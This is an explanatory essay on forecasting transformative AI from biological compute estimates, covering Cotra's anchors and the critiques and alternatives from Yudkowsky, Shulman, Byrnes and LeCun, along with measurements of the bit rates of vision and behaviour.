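The horizon length is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A language model gets feedback on each predicted token immediately, so its horizon is about a second. Someone choosing a research programme may have to wait years to learn whether the choice was good. If each data point takes a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives a technical reason to expect this. The estimate of how to correct the model becomes noisier as the horizon lengthens, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more samples.

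Cotra illustrates the effect with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People take hours to learn a game well, so she sets the horizon at one hour. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with three billion parameters and a running compute of 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Her formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for training, or $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOPs per dollar. If one second of play were enough to judge each change, the same model would cost less than $60,000 to train.

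Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon starts from the premise that a transformative model must be able to learn new skills efficiently, which she thinks is true. Animals evolved this ability through selection over whole lifetimes, and the average generation in the relevant period probably lasted months or years. Training a model to learn well might require tests of similar length.

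Developers may have ways around this. People can judge a model's action when it happens, without waiting for the consequences, just as parents approve of tooth-brushing decades before the benefits appear. A model can imitate experts, or build a long argument from short steps it has learned separately. It may also need few long examples if most of the difficulty lies in short-term skills. A game of Dota 2 lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

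The average horizon can therefore depend heavily on how training divides between short and long tasks. In one of Cotra's models, the timescales run from one second to a billion seconds in steps of ten, and each gets a fixed share of the data left over after the shorter ones. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth, and the choice changes the training compute by five orders of magnitude.

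Cotra dealt with this by splitting the range into three horizons: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to 32 years). Their median requirements are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOPs, and she weights them at 20, 30 and 15 percent.

### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the running compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but assumes far fewer parameters. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra uses this as the number of parameters, keeps the same relation between parameters and data, and sets the horizon between one and 32 years. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOPs. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that could each grow into a large brain, and researchers might also find a compact description to search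 over.

She doubted that anyone could do this soon. Each parameter in such a model would have to be used in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She also applied the anchor to mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the amount of training needed for learning to learn depended on the number of bytes in a genome, then training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games would cost only about $2 million, but researchers had tried and failed to build such systems. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network would need, and gave the anchor a weight of 10 percent.

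The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system in the history of animals. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra uses nematodes, small worms, as the average. She assumes 10²¹ of them alive at any moment, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOPs

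Cotra left the median at 10⁴¹ and gave this anchor 10 percent as well. She considered evolution wasteful because populations grew as large as the environment could support, regardless of how much computation that used, and because an animal's survival is a noisy signal of how good its brain is.

Others objected that the figure is too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that a computer would also have to simulate the world in which animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists Ege Erdil's estimate of 10⁴⁵ FLOPs for simulating the whole Earth, which may be why some later summaries give 10⁴⁵ for evolution itself. Erdil also suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. The same paper lists Marius Hobbhahn's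 argument that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the anchor deserves only 3 percent of the weight. These objections matter most to anyone who treats 10⁴¹ as a ceiling on what AI could require. They have less effect on Cotra's median date, because a requirement near that size would already not be met until late in the century or after it.

### From training compute to a date

Each of Cotra's weights is her probability that the anchor describes the least computation that would be enough for training with 2020 methods. The remaining 10 percent is her probability that even the computation of evolution would not be enough.

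| Anchor | What Cotra counts | Median FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation over 32 years, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized model, up to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a model with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Training a brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
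| Long-horizon network | Training a brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

To turn this into a date, Cotra needed the other three terms of the basic forecasting model. According to Shah, she expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's yearly output. She expected the computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years. She also expected better methods to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a total reduction of between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold. The halving time and the limit both depended on the anchor.

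A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these combine. If the largest economy then produces $50 trillion a year, the ceiling on spending is $500 billion. After thirty years of hardware improvements, a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs instead of 10¹⁷, so the largest run could use about 2 × 10³² FLOPs. If better software reduces the compute needed a thousandfold, that run is equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOPs with 2020 methods. This is more than the medians of four anchors, whose weights add up to 65 percent. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is lower than 65 percent because each median is the middle of a very wide range, and a medium-horizon model could easily need more than 2 × 10³⁵ FLOPs. Cotra combined the full ranges, and Astral Codex Ten gives her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

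Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody could afford the training run. Cotra noted that the technology itself might come later because of a shortage of suitable data or training environments, unforeseen engineering problems, or regulation. It might also come earlier, because a model that was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others could still transform the economy. She guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. The earliest median she considered plausible was 2040 and the latest 2080.

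David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, also criticized the mixture of anchors. He summarizes his main concern in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* as the draft's "ecumenical" approach. The anchors are closer to rival theories, of which at most one is right, than to independent measurements of one quantity. A statistician would average independent measurements, giving more weight to the precise ones, and get a narrower range. Averaging the lifetime and evolution anchors this way would give a figure that neither theory supports. A mixture suits rival theories better, but the result depends on the weights, which Cotra says rest on intuitions that may differ from person to person.

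*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra put most of her work into the 2020 requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into hardware prices, software and spending. Those three factors turned out to matter a great deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, a later comparison with real data found that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute.

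In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She changed it because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, and found that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. None of these reasons involved a new measurement of the brain. She also wrote that her earlier probabilities had "bounced around" and that on another day she would have given meaningfully different numbers.

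A reader commenting on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* raised a new result that suggested a later date. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that developers should increase data in proportion to parameters, which makes α about 1. Its rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about sixty times the number of data points behind Cotra's medians.

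### Is training more like evolution or like childhood?

Much of the spread in Cotra's estimates comes from uncertainty about what an AI's training corresponds to in nature. The natural starting point is 10²⁴ FLOPs if training corresponds to a childhood and 10⁴¹ FLOPs if it corresponds to evolution.

The size of the genome is the best argument for comparing childhood to training. The genome has 750 million bytes and the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which leaves at most one byte for every 130,000 synapses. Many of those bytes concern the rest of the body, so the genome can't list the strength of each synapse. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience, which adjusts synapses much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

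But the genome may specify how to learn. Cotra suggested that evolution shaped the brain's overall architecture, the rules by which synapses change, how children develop, and what people find interesting or rewarding. A short description of these could make a learner vastly more efficient. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, applies the same simple kind of correction after every batch of data, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies. Researchers had used the method for decades without dramatically reducing the data it needs, so Cotra doubted that they would soon design a learning procedure as efficient as a person's.

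Cotra expected that gradient descent would have to slowly produce a model that learns quickly by its own internal methods, an approach called meta-learning. On this view, the training run corresponds to evolution, and what the finished model learns while people use it corresponds to what a person learns in childhood. GPT-3 could already perform some new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. But Cotra noted that a person could do most of these tasks in under a minute from the description alone, so they were weak evidence of an ability to learn something new.

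The genome is small, but finding its contents may still have taken a lot of computation. A six-digit combination for a safe takes only about 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Engineers, however, may not need as much computation as evolution used. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution did in one second when the most advanced animals resembled tiny jellyfish, yet AlphaStar could play StarCraft as well as professionals.

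Researchers have also done some of evolution's work by finding network designs and training methods that a final training run doesn't have to rediscover. That run still has to supply the knowledge a person gains in childhood and some of the abilities a baby is born with, so its natural counterpart lies between one lifetime and all of evolution. Cotra's weights reflect this, with only 15 percent going to the two extremes combined. Those extremes are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, which leaves much room for disagreement. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the right counterpart would have little bearing on engineering, wherever it lies.

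### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Developers have since passed the lifetime figure. Training Meta's LLaMA-3 70B took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 500 times the lifetime figure. Newer models may have used more, but companies often don't disclose the amounts.

Grok 4 was better than most people at many written tasks, but it could not do everything a person can, such as join a company and keep improving at an unfamiliar job for months. So if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOPs was not enough to produce the full range of human abilities with the methods and data of 2025. A forecaster who had expected human-level AI as soon as training runs reached that total would have been wrong.

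The factor of 500 is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith's range, derived from synapses and neurons, runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the top of that range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOPs, and Grok 4's training used five times as much, compared with 50,000 times as much at the bottom.

Two systems can also use the same total computation but learn in very different ways. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at a human reading speed of about three tokens a second it runs at roughly 10¹² FLOP/s, which is about Cotra's estimate for a mouse brain. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly a third of a human lifetime's computation, but the process was something like a mouse-sized brain reading for a hundred human lifetimes. A model that ran at the human brain's rate and learned from a single lifetime of experience would be a closer test of the lifetime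 anchor, and Grok 4's total is not evidence of how such a model would perform.

Training with 10²⁴ FLOPs might still be enough. If Carlsmith's figure is about right, children grow into capable adults with that much computation, building on what evolution has already supplied. Today's models may use more because they have a worse starting point or learn less efficiently. Some of the extra computation also goes into knowledge no single person has, since a language model learns from more text than anyone could read. The total doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

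Grok 4 does not refute Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor either, which has a median of 10²⁸ FLOPs with 2020 methods. If software progress halved the requirement every three and a half years, as she assumed for this anchor, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs with 2020 methods, which is still below that median. Faster software progress would put the equivalent figure closer to the median or above it. Under her software assumptions, the run falls short of all her other medians by a factor of several thousand or more, so it does not test whether a transformative model needs as much computation as her short-horizon network or evolution anchors estimate.

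## The case that better software makes brain comparisons uninformative

Cotra assumes that better software lowers the computation an AI needs at a steady rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks software matters so much that forecasters should discard biological figures. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might learn, also believes that the decisive algorithm is still undiscovered. But he uses the brain to estimate how much computation that algorithm will need, and concludes that a gaming computer could run it.

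### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, presents his case as imaginary conversations with Moravec, with someone who has added up the computation of evolution, and with Open Philanthropy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI arrives when the available hardware rises to meet the hardware required.
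2. The hardware required depends on what researchers know about building minds, and it falls as they learn more.
3. Nobody can chart how that knowledge will grow, or how much hardware each level of knowledge would require.
4. The brain and evolution show only what natural processes used, with methods very different from an engineer's.
5. Therefore, knowing how much computation the brain or evolution used gives almost no information about the date.

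Yudkowsky illustrates why a trend is not enough with a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out when the danger becomes acute without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about different methods with a comparison to electric power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that a 20-watt computer would think like a person, or that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If matching the brain's resources were a sound way to forecast, it should work for energy as well as for computation. It fails for energy because brains and chips use energy very differently, and Yudkowsky argues that brains and AGI will also use computation very differently. He thinks people find the computation comparison more convincing only because they know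 so little about how brains compute or how AGI will.

The comparison shows that a shared resource isn't automatically a good measure, but it doesn't show that computation is as bad a measure as energy. The amount of thinking done per watt depends on both the program and the chip, and chips have improved by many orders of magnitude. The amount done per operation depends mainly on the program, so counting operations removes one of the two main sources of error. The error from differences between programs, which is the one Yudkowsky cares about, may still be very large.

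When Moravec wrote *Mind Children* in 1988, a programmer would write a chess program that searched through possible moves, and then simply run it. Moravec had no way of knowing that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, combined 107 separate models. Researchers then had no standard way to get better results by using far more computation to train one much larger model. Even with a perfect figure for the brain's running compute, a forecaster in 1988 would have missed the computation needed for training, which became the main requirement.

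Cotra's model does count training, and it accounts for better methods by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that this halving can represent a change of method. He argues that the same rate, applied to the past, implies that programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could match AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind unveiled a decade later, by using 8 to 16 times as much computation. In 2006 researchers were only starting to find ways to train networks more than a few layers deep. He expects the builders of AGI to use an approach that Cotra's model doesn't describe, rather than a more efficient version of the one it does.

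Yudkowsky is confident about the direction of the error, however. He thinks a sufficiently skilled builder could match a person with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain compensates by doing many things at once. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parts working in parallel can't always imitate a long sequence. He also claims that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, disagreed in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, placing the brain at about the physical limits that practical computers are now approaching. Even if Yudkowsky is right about energy, that alone doesn't determine how many operations thinking takes.

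His confidence here gives the biological figure some use as a limit on the compute a skilled builder would need to run AGI. The figure is not a limit on what the first people to build AGI would need, because they may know far less.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as a soft upper bound. He argued that a difference in method doesn't refute an estimate meant only as an upper bound. He guessed that engineers will need no more computation to produce intelligence than nature did. Even if training takes as much computation as evolution did, Cotra's model gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century.

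Yudkowsky had considered this defence in his dialogue, and answered that the compute a design needs is an upper bound only if the design works. He suspected that the GPT architecture, enlarged to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with the techniques of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This is a strong objection to her brain-sized networks, which get most of the weight in her forecast, because nobody had shown that such a network would learn what a person can. It is weaker against the evolution anchor, since evolution did produce intelligence. But he also doubts that engineers will find it easy to use what nature used. If they did, he argues, supercomputers should already do better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

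Karnofsky's reply therefore succeeds for the evolution anchor, provided that engineers can reproduce whatever in the environment made evolution work. But a limit near 10⁴¹ FLOPs is mainly evidence against forecasts that put AGI centuries away, and it doesn't help anyone choose between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2060.

The dialogue also includes the objection that if Cotra's estimate carries no information, Yudkowsky can't use it to predict that AGI will come earlier than she thought. He concedes that this is partly fair. He maintains that her biological estimate reveals very little about the date and, separately, that his own independently formed view of AI suggests her dates are too late.

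Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the estimate is informative even though it is too high. He argues that ordinary progress may halve the requirement every two and a half years, but that about once a decade an important new idea brings a larger reduction. He treats Cotra's medium- and long-horizon figures as soft upper bounds, so he expects transformative AI earlier than her median. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he wrote that 10³⁵ FLOPs would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and he put Cotra's probability of this at 50 percent. He also thought her brain-sized networks deserved less weight.

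Kokotajlo's defence is a good answer to the demand that forecasters discard the whole model. They can replace Cotra's estimate of the compute required with their own probabilities and keep her treatment of hardware, spending and software. But the more they rely on judgement for the requirement, the less the brain contributes to the result, so the defence supports the basic forecasting model better than it supports biological anchors.

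Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, defended the attention to hardware in the same comments. He argued that the computation available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware accounted for more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit between the two, so forecasters should model it most carefully. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces better algorithms every year. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computation would let an ELIZA-style chatbot, which follows simple hand-written rules, compete with GPT-3.

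Paul Christiano's figures from chess suggest that both are partly right. He estimated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship, which the program Fritz won, with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the computation far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By that standard, hardware had improved more. But if the target is the level of play of 2015, software looks much more important, because the old programs gain so little from extra computation that they can't realistically reach that level. Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed that every algorithm has a range in which more computation helps it, and that new algorithms matter largely because they extend the range.

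Shulman also suggested a way to forecast AGI without Yudkowsky's missing number, the computation AGI needs with the methods of a given year. He would spread the probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude where the requirement might lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ FLOPs. If developers raise effective compute from 10²⁶ to 10³¹ in a decade, they have a one-in-three chance of passing the requirement. If growth then slows to one order of magnitude a decade, the chance for each later decade is one in fifteen. The forecaster needs only rough ends for the range, which Shulman takes from biology. He thinks AGI is unlikely to need less computation than an insect's brain provides or more than evolution used.

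This is the best reply because it supports a conclusion about timing even though the threshold is unknown. Its weakness is that it depends on more computation continuing to help across the whole range. If current methods stop improving at some point, developers could increase computation by several orders of magnitude with no chance of success until somebody finds a new method.

Yudkowsky also appeals to the record of such forecasts. He cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that people always predict strong AI thirty years ahead, and Cotra's 2020 report fits it, with a median of 2050. The match may reflect forecasters' habits, but it doesn't identify an error in her calculation. Christiano objected that anyone who says a method never works should compare it with another, and he thought biological forecasts had done fairly well against the alternatives. Yudkowsky himself advises planning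 for no more than two years' warning, which may be prudent but doesn't give a date to compare with other forecasts.

### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft fly with engines and fixed wings instead of muscles and flapping wings, which shows that engineers can match a natural ability without copying nature's method. Birds are still better on some measures, such as the energy needed to make each kilogram, but aircraft are far more useful for transport and war. An AI could likewise do more than a brain while being less efficient.

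The history of flight also supports some of Yudkowsky's doubts about timing. In late 1903 Samuel Langley twice tried to launch an aircraft with a 52-horsepower engine, and both times it fell into the Potomac River. Nine days after the second attempt, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had worked out how to control an aircraft and had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so they needed much less power. People had long expected heavier-than-air flight, but Yudkowsky points out that two years before it happened, some of them still thought it was fifty years away.

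Engine power still mattered, because the steam engines of the early nineteenth century were too heavy for the power they produced. A forecaster could also have learned something from birds about how much power flight requires. Birds and aircraft both stay up by pushing air downwards, and the laws of motion relate the power this takes to weight, wingspan and speed. No known law similarly relates thinking to a number of operations, so a forecaster can't tell whether the brain's computation is close to what the task requires or is mostly a result of how neurons happen to work.

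### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes thinks the brain is good evidence about how much computation a better method would need. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which large language models lack. He points to the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, and regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain must fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has produced a useful simulation. He concludes that researchers have yet to discover a very powerful kind of learning algorithm.

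He guesses that a human-level system of this kind would need something like one consumer graphics card, both to run at human speed and to train from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, so the new system would need at most about 2 × 10²² FLOPs.

Carlsmith estimated running compute by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and by 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that reaches a synapse. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, prefers the low ends of these ranges. He assumes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

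Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very cautious upper limit, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to imitate its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them. He also cites a programmer who struggled to run a perfect software imitation of the Super Nintendo, a console of about 3 megahertz, at full speed on a PC running a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes thinks that not imitating neurons could reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, though he admits he offers no justification for this number.

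He gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough to run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. The first such system could need much more computing power.

Byrnes's estimate of the computation needed for running is only a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, and he disagrees with Cotra mostly about training. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, three times the computation he expects training to take. In effect, he accepts the lifetime anchor without Cotra's thousandfold increase. On his view, producing a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky's corresponding ratio for AI, apparently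 based on language models, was several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference, except that different algorithms behave differently.

### Memory, parameters and training time

One objection is that the brain has far too many synapses to store in a gaming computer's memory. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, they would take up 100 terabytes. Byrnes assumes a graphics card with 16 gigabytes, though the RTX 4090 has 24.

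He replies that the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses would suggest. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes. Some synapses may be duplicates, since each small area of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Synapses also perform calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

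In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his original odds, although a system that needed the full 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card. In a second correction, he acknowledged that a learner needs more capacity than its final knowledge takes up, perhaps because it must track many possibilities that turn out to be false. This is a bigger problem for training on one card than for running a finished system.

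Cannell, who commented on a draft, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because memory, not speed, is the limit. As Byrnes understands him, he also thinks that compressing the brain's knowledge would increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes answers that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and still uses less computation than the brain. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, while a tenth of the cortex uses 3 × 10¹² during a 0.3-second thought. But the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter gives about 10¹² for GPT-3, which reduces its advantage from tenfold to about threefold. That advantage also depends on treating one token prediction as equivalent to one thought.

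A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second but points out that they are "highly sparse". Few synapses are active at any moment, whereas a graphics card reaches its rated speed on large, regular blocks of numbers. A card rated for 10¹⁴ operations a second could therefore take much longer than a second to process one second of the brain's activity.

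The number of parameters also affects how much training a system needs. Byrnes mentions Shulman's argument that a learner with the brain's capacity would ideally train for millions of years, and that people learn for only decades because they die. If so, a machine with the same capacity might benefit greatly from far more training than Byrnes expects. Byrnes thinks the argument is partly true but doubts it is the main explanation. He considers the brain's memory too small to support the argument and sees little reason to expect the scaling laws of language models to hold for the cortex.

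Training time is another difficulty, because a machine that learned only at human speed would take two decades to train. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps two weeks on about ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. He assumes that the machine would learn at least a hundred times faster than people, by taking faster steps, learning from many experiences in parallel, and avoiding human inefficiencies. Ten H100s perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundred times his limit for the brain, so they could perform twenty years of brain computation at that limit in about ten weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require a further fivefold saving. He suggests that training on a single gaming card might take many months. But at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the card would need between seven and eight years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOPs, or a few times less with lower-precision arithmetic. His training times are plausible only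 if the algorithm needs considerably less computation than his upper limits.

Another commenter expects weaker versions of the new method to come before such an efficient system. These might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and developers would run them on large clusters. On this view, somebody will automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In an earlier essay, Byrnes described something similar as the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong. He thought researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

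### Two different conclusions about the brain

Yudkowsky also thinks AGI could run on very modest hardware. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes's estimate depends on a count of synapses, but Yudkowsky doesn't derive his view from such counts and rejects them as a basis for forecasting. If neuroscientists discovered that each synaptic event does the work of 10,000 FLOPs, Byrnes's upper limit would rise from about one graphics card to about 10,000, but Yudkowsky would have no reason to change his mind about when AGI will arrive.

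Byrnes doesn't get a precise date from the low estimate either. In 2025 he expected the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years" and added that nobody really knows. If he is right about the computation, suitable hardware has been on sale since 2022, and the date depends on when someone discovers the algorithm.

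## How much information the senses deliver, and whether it matters

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shares Byrnes's view that language models lack something essential. Part of his argument is that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on, and that a machine cannot learn how the world works from text alone. If he is right to count what children see, people also learn less efficiently than a comparison of words alone suggests. The argument depends on how fast the senses deliver information, and published figures range from about 10 bits per second to more than a billion.

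### From the eye to the keyboard

A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, can pick out one item from about a million.

The highest figures describe the eye's light-sensitive cells. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start from the cones, the cells that do almost all the work in everyday vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, and it fluctuates by about 1 millivolt even when the light stays the same, so the cone can signal about 100 distinct levels. It can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel then gives

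20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

for one cone, and 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second for the 6 million cones in one eye. This is a capacity, the most the cones could transmit if the light varied in the ideal way. A cone pointed at a plain wall transmits far less.

The signal leaves the eye through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Many kinds of neurons convey roughly 2 bits per spike, and strong stimuli can drive the fibres at about 50 spikes a second. Zheng and Meister therefore put the nerve's capacity at 10⁸ bits per second or less.

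Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information the eye sends during ordinary viewing. They recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing short films that imitated natural motion, such as the shift of the image when the eyes jump or an object moves. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times and treated variation in a cell's spikes between showings as noise. Subtracting this noise from the total variation left 6 to 13 bits per second per cell, depending on the type of cell. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres, which together send about 875,000 bits per second. The human optic nerve has ten times as many, so at the same rate per fibre it would send nearly 10⁷ bits per second. That is about a tenth of its capacity, mainly because the cells averaged only 3 to 8 spikes a second.

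Even 10⁷ bits per second may be too high. Koch and colleagues added up the cells' output as if each signal were independent, but neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so some of their information is redundant. *The restless brain*, a review article, gives only 10⁶ bits per second leaving the retina and 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The rate also changes during the day. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018), in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, found that the nerve's fibres fire more and convey more information in brighter light.

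Measurements of behaviour give far lower rates. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, people study a scrambled cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey, for recognising drawings of objects, are between 30 and 50 bits per second.

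Zheng and Meister call the gap of eight orders of magnitude between the cones and behaviour largely unexplained. Filtering accounts for some of it, since the retina alone compresses the signal at least tenfold. But the two figures also count different things. The cone figure includes every change of voltage that stands out from the noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the typing figure includes only what alters the outcome of the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. Ten bits per second therefore measures how fast people make choices that matter to a task, not how much the brain takes in while they make them.

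### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun made his calculation in a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. By this count, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model.

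*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces LeCun's calculation of the 20 megabytes per second, which multiplies two eyes by a million fibres per eye and 10 bytes per fibre per second. Ten bytes are 80 bits, about nine times the average that Koch and colleagues measured.

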